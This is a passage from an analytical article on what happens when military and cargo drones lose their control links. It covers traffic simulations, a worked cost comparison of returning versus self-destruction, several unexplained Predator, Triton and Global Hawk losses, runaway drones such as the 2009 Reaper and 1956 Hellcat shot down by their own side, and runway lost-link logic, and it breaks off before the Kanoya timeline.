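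The students also estimated a 9.7% chance that the drone would come too close to another aircraft before the controller noticed. Their model assumed that a conflict would always occur between 2 and 5.5 minutes after the loss, so this is not an estimate for real traffic. Even on that assumption, the two probability distributions in the presentation give about 2%, so the 9.7% looks unreliable.

The second model used MITRE's traffic software to count how many manoeuvres controllers would need to keep aircraft apart. It compared a drone that obeyed instructions, one that didn't respond but flew predictably, and one that flew unpredictably. Controllers would widen the sideways gap around the unpredictable drone from 5 to 15 nautical miles. The results were inconclusive. The software moved many aircraft slightly to keep all of them making progress, whereas a human controller would try to move as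 few as possible.

Later guidance gives controllers time to clear the way. In the sequence that RTCA adopted for its 2023 guidance, a drone first sends code 7400 and generally keeps to its current route for a set time before beginning any diversion, hold or return. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues tested part of this guidance at NASA in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, simulating 99 cargo-drone flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas among the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights.

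On most routes the standard procedure worked reasonably well, but on the route from Shreveport it took the drone directly over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. The median flight on that route came within 3 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of six other aircraft. A detour around the busy area reduced that to three. The other aircraft were recorded traffic and couldn't move aside, so these counts measure how much work the drone would create for controllers and other pilots, and do not predict near misses.

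A uniform rule can therefore be predictable and still send a drone to the wrong place. MITRE has proposed that remote pilots electronically send each drone's contingency routes to the air traffic system, so that controllers could see the plan for that aircraft instead of relying on a general rule.

### A worked example: return or self-destruct?

The following illustration uses invented costs to compare returning with self-destruction. Suppose that destroying the aircraft costs 20 units. Returning costs 1 if the cause of the lost link is innocent, mostly for the abandoned mission, and 100 if the cause is hostile and leads to capture. Let *p* be the chance that the cause is hostile, given that the link has been down long enough to trigger the default. Then:

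expected cost of returning = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 100 = 1 + 99*p*

Returning is the better choice when 1 + 99*p* is less than 20, or when *p* is below 19/99 (about 19%). The average loss from returning is 10.9 at a 10% chance of a hostile cause and 30.7 at a 30% chance.

The result depends heavily on the cost of capture. If capture costs only 25, returning is better when 1 + 24*p* is less than 20, so the limit on *p* rises to 19/24, or about 79%.

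| Cost of capture | Returning is better while the chance of a hostile cause is below |
|---|---|
| 25 | 79% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 200 | 10% |

A Reaper probably belongs near the top of this table. The United States has lost dozens, so an adversary may learn little from capturing one more wreck. A secret aircraft such as the RQ-170, one of which Iran captured in 2011, belongs further down.

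Before take-off, planners have to estimate the chance that a lost link would have a hostile cause, because any self-destruct equipment and the rule for using it must already be on board. The crew may be able to change the rule while the link works, but once the link fails, nobody can tell the aircraft that the cause was accidental, such as a power cut in Nevada. The estimate also has to suit each flight, since an attack is far less likely over a training range at home than beside an enemy's border.

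The length of the outage matters too. Suppose hostile action causes 2 of every 100 lost links on a route, and 90 of the other 98 links recover within ten minutes while the 2 hostile outages continue. At the moment of loss, the chance of a hostile cause is 2%, far below the 19% limit. After ten minutes, 2 of the 10 remaining outages are hostile, so the chance is 20%, just above the limit. A planner could therefore program the aircraft to wait before choosing, but would still need to work out these numbers in advance.

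This simplified example allows only two responses, leaving out circling and landing. It assumes that every innocent loss ends in a safe return, although the same fault might disable both the radio and the flight controls. It also assumes that every hostile loss ends in capture, although an aircraft that is only being jammed might still find its way home with good inertial navigation. If only half of the hostile losses led to capture and the other half cost 1, the limit would double to about 38%.

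On the other hand, the example treats self-destruction as certain to work and equally harmful wherever the aircraft falls. Over a town, the loss could be far greater than 20. The calculation also starts only after the link has failed, so it leaves out accidents like those of 1999 and 2007, in which the termination system itself destroyed the aircraft. A full comparison would count that risk on every flight.

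Finally, the example treats the chance of a hostile cause as the same whatever default the planners choose, but an enemy may learn the default and respond to it. If a drone destroys itself whenever its link fails, the enemy has more reason to use jammers, because they become a cheap way to destroy it. A drone that always flies home gives the enemy more reason to track it or interfere with its navigation.

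## Drones that never flew their programmed route home

On 21 July 2008, a power failure at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico cut the links to three Predators over Afghanistan. The crews reconnected with two of the aircraft once the power was back. The third should have returned to base by itself, but it had disappeared about 100 nautical miles north-north-east of Kandahar, and searchers never found it.

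According to The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* (2014), investigators speculated that the Predator had flown into hazardous weather and crashed. The power cut alone can't explain the loss, because the other two aircraft survived it. A storm may have disabled the Predator before it started for home, or the Predator may have followed its stored route correctly and flown into a storm that a pilot with a working link might have steered around. Without wreckage or a radar track, nobody can tell which happened.

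A lost-link procedure has failed if an aircraft that can still fly departs from its stored plan or follows the plan into a storm. A crash is not evidence against the procedure if lightning or an electrical fault had already left the aircraft unable to fly, because no stored plan could have saved it.

### Five missing Predators

At least five Predators disappeared after a lost link between 2008 and 2017 and left no wreckage that anyone could find.

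| Date of loss | Time in flight | Height | Weapons | Cause according to investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2008 | – | – | Hellfire missiles | Possibly weather |
| 13 May 2009 | About 5 hours | Well above a mountain range | Hellfire missiles | Undetermined |
| 5 June 2011 | 19.5 hours | About 23,000 feet | One Hellfire missile | Lightning |
| 10 July 2011 | 19 hours | – | One Hellfire missile | Undetermined |
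| 4 September 2017 | 16 hours | About 13,000 feet | – | Lost link, for unknown reasons |

The June 2011 accident was the only one in which any data arrived after the link failed. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 07-3204* describes a flight in cloud near thunderstorms, supporting ground troops under fire. The pilot had asked to descend into clear air, but controllers refused because other aircraft supporting the same troops were flying just below. A new crew then took over and turned north-east, where the sky looked clearest. At 12:18:09 Greenwich time the aircraft reported icing conditions, and 40 seconds later the satellite link failed.

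About 90 seconds after that, the crew's display briefly showed data indicating that the Predator was out of control. General Atomics examined the recorded data and found that the aircraft had dropped 16,500 feet in 136 seconds. Every part of the primary control module had stopped communicating at once, and the 28-volt electrical supply had fallen to 22 volts. Two earlier Predators had shown very similar symptoms after known lightning strikes. The head of the investigation concluded that there was "clear and convincing evidence" of lightning.

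The Predator was programmed to circle for about 30 minutes and then return to Jalalabad, arriving at about 14:38. Commanders sent a crewed reconnaissance aircraft to the drone's last known position, but the storm kept it away. Somebody reported a fireball in the area. At 13:17 the base recalled all its aircraft because of the weather.

The lost-link procedure did not fail here, since a Predator falling at that speed could not have followed any route. But the plan did have a weakness, because if the lightning had cut only the link, the Predator might have circled near a growing thunderstorm for half an hour with nobody to steer it clear.

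The June data also help interpret the loss of a Predator that disappeared in clear skies in May 2009. The crew lost the return link first, and the transponder signal stopped three minutes later. At the rate of descent seen in June 2011, an aircraft would fall about 22,000 feet in three minutes, so the transponder may have kept working until the Predator hit the ground. A power supply that failed in stages would also fit this sequence. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) says that the board ruled out weather, icing, crew performance, fuel starvation and poor maintenance, but could not find the cause. The Washington Post reports that a sergeant suggested someone else on the same frequencies could have taken over or disabled the aircraft. Investigators found no evidence of hacking.

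Another Predator had crashed three weeks earlier, minutes after it also lost its return link. Searchers found its wreckage the next day, downwind of its last reported position. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) attributes the crash to a catastrophic electrical failure, most likely a short circuit on the 28-volt power lines. The wreckage was too badly damaged for the board to locate the short circuit more precisely. The May aircraft may have had the same kind of failure, but the board could not check without wreckage.

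The Predator lost in July 2011 gave even less warning. According to the U.S. Air Force, it was flying level on a clear night with a normal satellite signal and 138 gallons of fuel. A radar search began within three minutes but failed to find the aircraft, which the board thought might mean it was no longer in the air. General Atomics thought that a single catastrophic failure had most likely cut the link and ended control of the aircraft at the same time, because the landing crew could not pick up the aircraft although it had been within radio range, and it never began its emergency mission.

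That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Controllers might have missed the Predator even while it was still gliding, because its transponder was not working. The head of the board declined to name a cause.

In its U.S. Air Force report, the 2017 board gave the cause as a lost link "followed by an inability to reestablish link for unknown reasons". This describes what the crew experienced but doesn't explain why the aircraft disappeared, since a Predator that has only lost its link should fly home. The weather was clear, and the search along the aircraft's emergency route found no certain trace of it.

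An Air Force engineering office studied the cockpit's data logs and found no malfunction. But the logs contain only what the return link delivered, so they don't show what the aircraft did after that link dropped. The Air Force also did not appoint the board until July 2018, more than ten months after the loss. Investigators therefore could not establish whether the emergency mission had failed or the aircraft had been unable to fly it.

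According to The Washington Post, the transponder also stopped working in all four of the earlier cases. That makes an onboard power failure more likely, even in the July 2008 case, where a power cut thousands of miles away broke the link.

### When one fault disables both the link and the autopilot

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that disables both a system and its backup. A lost-link procedure is a backup for the pilot's control link, but the radio and the autopilot are on the same aircraft and share much of its electrical system.

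On the Predator, the data link and the flight computer relied on much of the same hardware. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Predator accident report released* describes the primary control module as the aircraft's "brain". The module prepared sensor and control data for transmission, relayed instructions from the ground and contained the flight computer. A single dual alternator regulator managed power from both the alternators and the backup batteries, so a faulty regulator could cut power to the flight computer even if the batteries were full. According to the command, any uncorrected power interruption would have led to a lost link and possibly the loss of the aircraft.

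Short circuits repeatedly kept drones from flying their programmed route home. On 1 August 2008, a Predator carrying two Hellfire missiles crashed near Balad in Iraq after a short circuit disrupted power to the primary control module and other critical parts. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, the fault could have been in one alternator, its regulator, or the cable connecting them.

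In June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire in a Predator's engine compartment. The fire damaged the electrical system, data link and flight controls before the engine stopped, and the U.S. Air Force found that this damage prevented the aircraft from flying its lost-link route. In January 2016, the primary control module failed on another Predator. The Air Force report describes several warnings before the crash, including failed ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft).

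Lightning can also damage equipment far from the radio. In October 2015, a Predator crew reported a lost link and a crash south-east of Baghdad. *Lightning Strike Brought Down Predator Drone* (2016) quotes the Air Force's finding that high voltage had spread through the wiring and damaged the control modules in both wings. Without those modules, the aircraft could not have flown, even if its flight computer worked and its stored route was correct.

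A damaged aircraft may also carry out a different stored response from the one its crew expected. On 29 March 2013, lightning cut the satellite link to a Predator north-east of Kandahar and damaged other electrical systems. Aviation Safety Network, whose entry relies on The Washington Post's database, reports that the Predator then automatically entered flight termination mode and shut down its engine. It may have been too damaged to fly home.

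Lost-link procedures work best when the fault is outside the aircraft. If a ground station loses power, a satellite terminal fails or a hill blocks the signal, the autopilot still has electricity, sensors and control surfaces. In July 2008, at least two of the three Predators survived an outage of this kind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 lost links, 990 with a cause outside the aircraft and 10 from an electrical failure on board. The stored plan works in 988 of the external cases and none of the electrical ones. The procedure has succeeded 98.8% of the time, yet electrical failures account for 10 of the 12 crashes. Better routes could save at most two aircraft, while a better power supply might save ten. Investigators who study only the crashes would miss the 988 successes, and the procedure would appear never to work.

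The transponder can help a crew tell what kind of failure has occurred. If controllers still receive the lost-link code, the aircraft has electrical power and may be able to follow its plan. If the transponder stops along with the link, an onboard failure is much more likely, and the crew has less reason to wait for the aircraft to appear on its emergency route.

Designers can give the autopilot its own battery, wiring and computer so that a single fault is less likely to disable both the autopilot and the radio link. This goes further than NATO's rule on power for emergency recovery. Separate equipment adds weight, though, and a fire or lightning strike can still damage both sets if they are close together.

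### The New Mexico crash of October 2013

On 30 October 2013, an unarmed Predator lost its satellite link, flipped over and crashed about 8.6 miles north-west of Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. The Washington Post's *Predator drone crashed in New Mexico after losing communications link* (2014) reports that the Air Force blamed a "commanded symmetric pitch" and found that the loss of communications contributed substantially to the crash.

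The phrase suggests that a command moved the control surfaces on both sides of the tail together, forcing the nose up or down. The investigation cleared the pilots and the rest of the crew of wrongdoing but did not determine how the aircraft received or produced the command.

The lost link narrows down where the command came from. It may have been the last command to arrive before the signal dropped, or equipment on board may have generated it afterwards. In the second case, the aircraft's response to the lost link might have made it lose control, which would be a serious failure of the procedure. A faulty flight computer could have done the same without ever starting the emergency mission. The published finding doesn't establish which of these happened, so this crash is only a possible example of a failed procedure.

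The Air Force did not convene accident investigation boards, which write its public reports, for two Reapers that crashed at Holloman in August and October 2011, although both accidents were in the most severe category. There is no public finding on whether a lost link contributed to either crash.

### Drones that flew on without following their plan

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from southern Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to its airfield, but it flew about 23 miles north-north-west and entered restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city. Operators regained control through another ground control station and landed it safely.

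The Navy blamed a software problem that kept the Fire Scout from following its stored instructions. This is the clearest failure of a lost-link procedure among the losses and near-losses from 2008 to 2017, because the helicopter could still fly and be controlled. It flew 23 miles and responded to its operators' commands once the second station restored the link.

Extra batteries would not have helped the Fire Scout, because the fault was in its software. Unlike a wiring fault, which may affect only one aircraft, a software fault can be present in every aircraft that runs the same version. It can also stay hidden through many normal flights, because the faulty instructions may run only when the link fails. Testers therefore need to cut the link deliberately in different phases of flight, and to have another way of regaining control if the aircraft does something unexpected. The Fire Scout's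 operators had a second ground station for this.

The US Army launched a $1.5 million Shadow drone from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona on 31 January 2017 and lost track of it during a training exercise. A hiker found it ten days later, broken in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado. Vanian (2017) reports in *A Military Drone Took A 600-Mile Joyride Across the U.S* that it had flown about 600 miles and climbed above 12,000 feet to clear several mountain ranges.

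Vanian gives the Shadow's normal range as 77 miles, but that is probably the range of its control link, not how far it can fly on a full tank. Without an instruction to stop, the drone could keep flying until its fuel ran out, which would help explain the distance it covered.

Under the Shadow's standard instructions, the engine should have stopped after at most an hour at the holding point. A 600-mile flight would have taken a Shadow several hours, so the engine evidently ran much longer than an hour. The drone must also have stayed reasonably stable to cross the mountains.

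The Army did not explain the incident, and Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, speculated that the emergency system had failed. That is likely, but it could have failed at several points. The aircraft may not have detected that its link was lost, or it may have detected the loss but failed to turn. It might also have followed a wrong instruction, because a mistake in the holding point's coordinates could send a working drone hundreds of miles away. In each case the procedure as a whole failed, since it neither kept the Shadow in its reserved airspace nor ended the flight.

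These failures endanger more people than an immediate crash does. A Predator that loses all power comes down fairly near its last known position, but a working drone that doesn't follow its programmed route can reach anywhere its remaining fuel allows. In September 2009, the Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan after losing control of it.

### The Triton and Global Hawk losses of 2026

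Two more large surveillance drones crashed in 2026 after communications trouble. The first, an MQ-4C Triton, is a naval drone closely related to the Global Hawk. It was flying back to its base in Sicily in April. The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026) reports that it descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes before its signal disappeared. Its transponder had reportedly changed to the emergency code, 7700, and towards the end it appeared to be heading for Iran.

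The descent averaged just over 2,800 feet per minute, less than half the rate of the Predator that fell out of control in June 2011. The Triton may therefore have been under some form of automatic control, but the descent rate isn't enough to tell whether it was following a lost-link plan. The Navy later confirmed the crash, and TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* (2026) says there was no indication of hostile fire. The change of code suggests that the Triton had a problem beyond its radio. It counts here only as a lost aircraft because the evidence doesn't show how its lost-link procedure performed.

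The second loss was a Japanese Global Hawk on 15 September. It had left Misawa Air Base in northern Japan, and the air force chief said only that it was not on a training flight, according to *Japanese Global Hawk drone splashes down in crash* (Arthur, 2026). *空自グローバルホーク墜落から1か月、胴体の一部を回収 鳥取県沖* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report based on the air force's bulletins, gives the most detailed timeline. The drone took off at about 10:20, its connection to a communications device failed at 12:55, and it vanished from radar at about 12:58, some 50 kilometres north of the Tottori coast.

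The air force believes the drone crashed just after it left radar, according to the Associated Press's *Japan says its surveillance drone probably crashed off its northwestern coast* (2026). If so, it fell very fast or was flying well below its maximum height. It would have had to descend at 20,000 feet per minute to reach the sea from 60,000 feet in three minutes, nearly three times the June 2011 Predator's rate. It could also have vanished from radar because its transponder failed, and then taken longer to come down.

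A coast guard helicopter saw debris at about 14:19, and the air force confirmed the crash from photographs that evening. Searchers later found what appeared to be the fuselage on the seabed, 200 to 300 metres down. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Japan air force starts recovery of crashed Global Hawk drone* (2026) reports that officials saw no sign of foul play and were working with the US military and the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman. The officials grounded Japan's two remaining Global Hawks except for necessary missions.

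Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that in August 2011 a controller in California lost every sensor and control link to an American Global Hawk over Afghanistan, several hours into its flight. The controller followed the proper procedures but could not regain contact, and investigators found no clear cause for the crash.

On 17 October, salvage crews raised what appeared to be part of the fuselage, giving the Japanese investigators wreckage to examine, which the boards on the five missing Predators never had. It may show whether an electrical failure, a fire or structural damage preceded the crash. As of 19 October, the air force had not said whether the communications fault and the crash were connected.

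## The runaway Reaper of 2009 and other drones shot down by their own side

On 13 September 2009 an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew and headed for Tajikistan. Unlike the Fire Scout's operators a year later, the crew did not reconnect in time, so commanders had to choose between shooting the aircraft down and letting it leave Afghanistan. An American fighter hit the Reaper's engine with a missile, and the drone struck a mountain in north-eastern Afghanistan at about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time.

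### What happened over Afghanistan

In the first official account, *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), issued the same day, U.S. Air Forces Central said that the crew had lost "positive control" of the aircraft. The Reaper stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. The command had no reports of injuries or damage to civilian property.

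Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* reports that an F-15E fired one Sidewinder, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile, at the drone. Captain Frank Hartnett, an Air Force spokesman, said it was the first Reaper crash due to loss of control. Air & Space Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* quotes him as saying that commanders gave the order to shoot it down only after "exhausting all options" for regaining control.

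The fullest account came out in July 2010, when WikiLeaks published about 92,000 classified American reports from the war. Chivers, Gall and colleagues describe the incident from those records in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*. The Reaper was over southern Afghanistan when it lost the satellite link to its pilot in the United States, who tried repeatedly to regain control. As a last resort, commanders sent the F-15E to stop the drone before it reached Tajikistan, and ground controllers picked an unpopulated area for the attack.

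The missile destroyed the Reaper's engine, and then the satellite link came back. It was too late to save the aircraft, so controllers steered it into a remote mountainside in Badakhshan, a province in north-eastern Afghanistan.

The leaked account is consistent with the official statement. Both put the crash at 5:30, and the Reaper could have hit a mountain with or without someone steering it. But the official statement did not mention that the link had been restored, so readers would have assumed that the missile alone determined where the Reaper came down.

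Steering a crippled drone into a mountain was also an established practice. The Washington Post found six occasions between 2006 and 2012 when pilots did this after an engine began to fail. Military guidelines treated a crash into a remote peak as safer than a landing attempt that might end with the drone falling on someone. This makes the leaked version easier to believe, although the press accounts that repeat it all depend on the same records.

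Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) says the fighter was based at Bagram, north of Kabul. Mail & Guardian's *Reaper drones bring remote control death* (2010), an article from The Guardian, reports that the Reaper was carrying a full load of weapons and was only a short distance from the border when the fighter shot it down. A full load at the time was four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs.

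None of these accounts gives the time the link failed, so it is uncertain how much warning commanders had. Kandahar, the main base in the south, is about 400 nautical miles from central Badakhshan, a distance a Reaper cruising at 200 knots would cover in two hours. Commanders may have had roughly that long, or much less if the crew first expected the aircraft to turn back by itself. An F-15E flying at 500 knots could reach the same area from Bagram in under 20 minutes.

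### Why the Reaper did not fly home

According to Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009), the drone should have circled and then headed home if the link stayed down.

Published accounts do not explain why the Reaper flew towards Tajikistan instead. They do not describe the emergency mission stored in it that day or establish whether it ever detected that it had lost its link. The final minutes show that its radio and flight controls could still work, unlike those of a Predator that has lost all electrical power, but they do not show what went wrong earlier.

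An accident board would normally answer such questions, and the Air Force said on the day of the crash that it would convene one. Hartnett expected the findings to take months. No report from that board appears to be public.

Drone Wars UK, a British group that keeps a database of large military drone crashes, classifies the Reaper case as a lost link but cites only a press report for it. The group cites Air Force investigations for 8 of the 18 Air Force losses it lists for 2009. The lack of a cited investigation for the Reaper is weak evidence that no report exists, because the database has gaps. For a Predator that crashed nine days before the Reaper, the group cites only the leaked war records, although the U.S. Air Force released a board's findings in February 2010 and blamed a mechanical failure.

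The Air Force also left the Reaper's shootdown and other drone losses out of its accident statistics, according to The Nation. Anyone who used those figures to count crashes after a lost link would miss one of the most serious cases.

The phrase "positive control" doesn't help much to identify the cause either, because it describes only what the crew could no longer do. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 crashes in northern Syria* (2016) uses the same phrase about a Reaper that coalition aircraft later destroyed on the ground. Drone Wars UK, citing findings the Air Force later published, attributes that crash to a mechanical failure. For the 2009 Reaper, the public still has only the initial description and the leaked records.

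### Three other shootdowns

At least three other runaway drones have come under fire from their own side. The US Air Force attacked a Navy target drone over California in 1956, Ukraine shot down one of its Bayraktar TB2s over Kyiv in 2023, and Russia shot down an S-70 over eastern Ukraine in 2024.

| Drone | Warning time | Means at hand | Result | Harm on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F6F-5K, 1956 | Unknown, but enough for a long chase | Two interceptors with 208 unguided rockets | Every attack failed | Rockets damaged homes and burned about 1,000 acres |
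| MQ-9 Reaper, 2009 | Unpublished, perhaps up to two hours | One fighter with guided missiles | Engine destroyed | None reported |
| Bayraktar TB2, 2023 | Less than about three hours | Mobile ground teams | Drone destroyed | A fire from falling debris |
| S-70, 2024 | Unpublished | A fighter flying close by | Drone destroyed | A reported house fire, and wreckage in enemy hands |

#### California, 1956

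The F6F-5K was a Hellcat, a propeller-driven fighter from the Second World War, that the Navy had converted into a remotely controlled target. One took off from Point Mugu, on the coast north-west of Los Angeles, at 11:34 a.m. on 16 August 1956 for a missile test over the Pacific. It soon stopped responding to commands, probably because the transmitter on the ground or the receiver on board had failed, and began a gentle climbing turn towards the city.

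The Navy had no aircraft available that could shoot down the Hellcat, so it called an Air Force base five miles away. Two F-89D Scorpion interceptors caught up with the drone at 30,000 feet, north-east of Los Angeles. Each carried 104 unguided rockets, and a single hit could have destroyed the target. The crews followed the drone as it circled over Santa Paula and waited until it reached open country before they fired.

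Because the drone kept turning, the crews chose an automatic mode for attacking from the side, but a design flaw in the fire-control system stopped the rockets from launching. They switched to manual fire, but had to aim by eye because the Air Force had removed the aircraft's gun sights when it installed the automatic system. They fired all 208 rockets in several passes. A few bounced off the underside of the Hellcat without exploding.

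The drone eventually ran out of fuel and spiralled down into the desert about eight miles east of Palmdale's airport. It cut three power cables on the way but did no other damage.

The rockets did far more damage, though they killed nobody. They started brush fires that took 500 firefighters two days to control, and one fire came within 300 feet of an explosives plant. Other rockets fell on Palmdale, where fragments went through the window of one house and ended up in a kitchen cupboard. Another rocket destroyed a truck just after two men had left it to eat in the shade.

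The incident became known as the "Battle of Palmdale". With hindsight, the Air Force would have done better to leave the drone alone, but the crews could not have known that it would come down in the desert. It had already flown over Los Angeles once and turned back towards the city during the chase. The decision to shoot was defensible, but it was a mistake to rely on a weapon that nobody could aim and that would explode wherever it landed if it missed.

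#### Kyiv, 2023

The Bayraktar TB2 is an armed Turkish drone that weighs up to about 700 kilograms, much less than the Reaper. Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023) quotes a Ukrainian Air Force statement that one lost control at about 20:00 on 4 May, during a scheduled flight in the Kyiv region. The Air Force decided that an uncontrolled drone over the capital could have "undesirable consequences" and sent mobile fire groups, small truck-borne teams with machine guns or shoulder-fired missiles. The news was published by 23:06, so the episode lasted at most about three hours.

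Those teams were already on duty because Russia was attacking the city. The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces* notes that the incident came a day after drone attacks on the Kremlin, during retaliatory Russian strikes on Kyiv. The strikes also made the drone harder to identify. The Kyiv Independent's *Air Force reports destroying Ukrainian Bayraktar drone that lost control over Kyiv* (2023) called it one of several drones shot down that evening, but an Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, later said it had been the only one over the city.

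Many residents could see the shooting. Euronews' *Ukraine shoots down its own drone over Kyiv* (2023) places the drone in the centre of the capital. In Ukrinform's *Downed Bayraktar TB2 was only drone in Kyiv airspace*, Ihnat says that a widely shared video was misleading, because a drone that seems directly overhead may be five or more kilometres away. Officials reported no casualties, but debris started a fire in a building.

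That was minor compared with an armed drone crashing at random in a city, but it was also partly luck. Controllers in Afghanistan could wait until the Reaper was over empty mountains, but there was no empty ground near the drone over Kyiv, and bullets that missed it could also land in the city. The Air Force suspected a technical malfunction, but its public statements do not establish whether the TB2 had lost its control link or had some other fault, or what its stored plan was.

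#### Eastern Ukraine, 2024

The S-70 Okhotnik is an experimental Russian combat drone shaped like a flying wing and weighing about 20 tonnes. On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter shot one down near Kostiantynivka, a town in the part of the Donetsk region that Ukraine then held. Video from the ground showed the trails of two aircraft close together before one was hit and fell.

Russia did not explain the incident at the time. Many analysts concluded that the drone's operators had lost control and that the fighter destroyed it to keep it from coming down intact in Ukrainian territory. The video partly supports this, because a pilot flying so close to the drone is unlikely to have mistaken it for an enemy aircraft. But the video does not show whether the control link had failed, and Russia released no technical findings that could settle this.

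The wreck fell on the Ukrainian side of the front. Early local reports described a house on fire. Ukrainian specialists collected the remains, which included parts of a glide bomb, an unpowered bomb with wings that let it fly further. If Russia wanted to protect the drone's secrets, the shootdown succeeded only in part. Ukraine got wreckage, which is less useful than a complete aircraft, but it would have got nothing if Russia had shot the drone down over Russian-held ground.

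### What a shootdown depends on

Unlike the other methods, a fighter or a ground team can stop a runaway drone without relying on the drone's own systems. An electrical fault that disables the radio can also disable an onboard flight termination system. According to Popular Science, crews could order a Reaper or Predator to erase its data, but the order might never arrive if the link was dead. The magazine also reports that American drones had no self-destruct mechanism in 2009, although at least one Predator had carried one two years earlier.

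In exchange, a shootdown depends on conditions outside the drone that its designers cannot build in.

#### Tracking the drone

The military can shoot down a runaway drone only if someone knows where it is. In 2009 commanders knew the Reaper's course well enough to predict that it would leave Afghanistan, though the published accounts don't describe how they tracked it. The Shadow that left Arizona in 2017 flew for hours, but the Army didn't know where it was and could not have directed a fighter pilot to it.

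Tracking is hardest when an electrical fault has also silenced the transponder, especially if the drone is small or flying low among mountains.

#### Reaching it in time

The time available to stop a drone depends on how far it is from the place it must not reach. In a hypothetical case, a drone loses its link 200 nautical miles from a border and flies towards it at 200 knots, so it will cross in 60 minutes. Its crew spends 20 minutes trying to reconnect. Commanders take another 5 minutes to order a shootdown, and a fighter takes off 10 minutes after that, when the drone is 83 nautical miles from the border.

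If the fighter starts 100 nautical miles behind the drone and flies at 500 knots, it gains on the drone at 300 knots and catches it in 20 minutes. It then has 5 minutes left before the drone reaches the border.

The 5-minute margin gives the crew only 3 more minutes for troubleshooting. For every extra minute the fighter spends on the ground, the drone flies another 3.3 nautical miles, which adds 40 seconds to the chase. Each minute of delay therefore uses up 1 minute and 40 seconds of the margin.

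This is a reason to question a rule like the one Hartnett described, under which commanders try everything else first. The rule makes sense because links usually come back, and the Reaper's did, just after the missile hit. But commanders can launch a fighter without committing to shoot the drone down. If the fighter in the example took off 10 minutes after the link was lost, it would reach the drone in a little over 3 minutes. It could then fly alongside for more than 45 minutes while the crew kept trying to restore the link, and its pilot could report what the drone was doing.

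Shooting down a runaway drone requires a suitable aircraft or ground team nearby. The United States had fighters at Bagram because it was fighting a war in Afghanistan, and Ukraine had gunners around Kyiv because of Russian attacks. In 1956 the nearest interceptors were five miles from Point Mugu, but their weapons did not work as intended. A drone flying over an ocean or a thinly defended country may be hours from any aircraft that could stop it.

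Once a drone crosses a border, its owner may need another government's permission to follow it, and that government may have to act first. Turkish forces shot down a stray drone in December 2025, and the country's defence ministry described the operation as difficult (Yaylali, 2025, *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*). A fully armed Reaper flying into Tajikistan would have left Tajik officers to work out whether it was an accident or an attack.

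#### Bringing it down over safe ground

A drone hit by a missile keeps moving forward as it falls. The Reaper whose engine stopped in 2025 glided for nearly ten minutes, which at 100 knots is about 17 nautical miles, far enough to reach a town from empty country. In 2009, controllers regained the link to the damaged Reaper and could choose where it crashed. Without the link, it might have kept gliding in whatever direction it was pointing, possibly across the border.

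A missile that breaks the drone apart makes the landing point easier to predict but scatters debris over a wider area. Gunners also have to consider where their misses will land. Shooting down a drone takes few guided missiles, but the Scorpions fired 208 rockets over inhabited valleys and endangered many more people than the drone did.

Whether ground counts as safe also depends on who controls it. Near a front line, the fighter may have to fire early, over friendly territory, while the operators still have some hope of getting their aircraft back.

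## Link loss on the runway and the return of control

In 2009, the restored satellite link let controllers steer the damaged Reaper into an empty mountainside, but regaining a link near a runway can cause a working aircraft to crash. In August 2023, a Reaper lost its command link just after landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan and took off again by itself, as designed. It crashed because the link came back while the pilot's throttle was still at idle.

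### Why the runway needs its own default

A few seconds without a pilot matter little at cruising height, because the aircraft has thousands of feet of air below it. On a runway, the aircraft cannot circle while it waits for the link to return, and even a short wait can take it off the pavement. At 50 knots it travels about 84 feet per second, and a 150-foot-wide runway leaves only 75 feet on either side of the centre line. Braking may also be unsafe, because nobody is steering and the remaining runway may be too short.

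General Atomics therefore gave its drones a separate response for this part of the flight, called high-speed lost-link logic. Once the aircraft is moving fast enough, the autopilot applies full power and takes off. U.S. Air Force investigators say this is meant to get the aircraft away from the ground, people and buildings so that it can regain the link or fly to a recovery location. The aircraft climbs to a preset height on a preset heading, usually that of the runway, and then begins its emergency mission.

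This default works only if the aircraft is already pointing down the runway, has enough pavement left and is fit to fly. If a pilot is abandoning a take-off because the engine is failing, full power is the wrong response.

### Thirty-three seconds at Kanoya

The Kanoya pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft came in too high, so he took over and landed it manually. That decision mattered later because an aircraft being flown by hand when its link fails goes back to following the pilot's controls when the link returns. If it was already flying automatically, it stays under automatic control.

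The Air Force report gives the sequence in Greenwich time:

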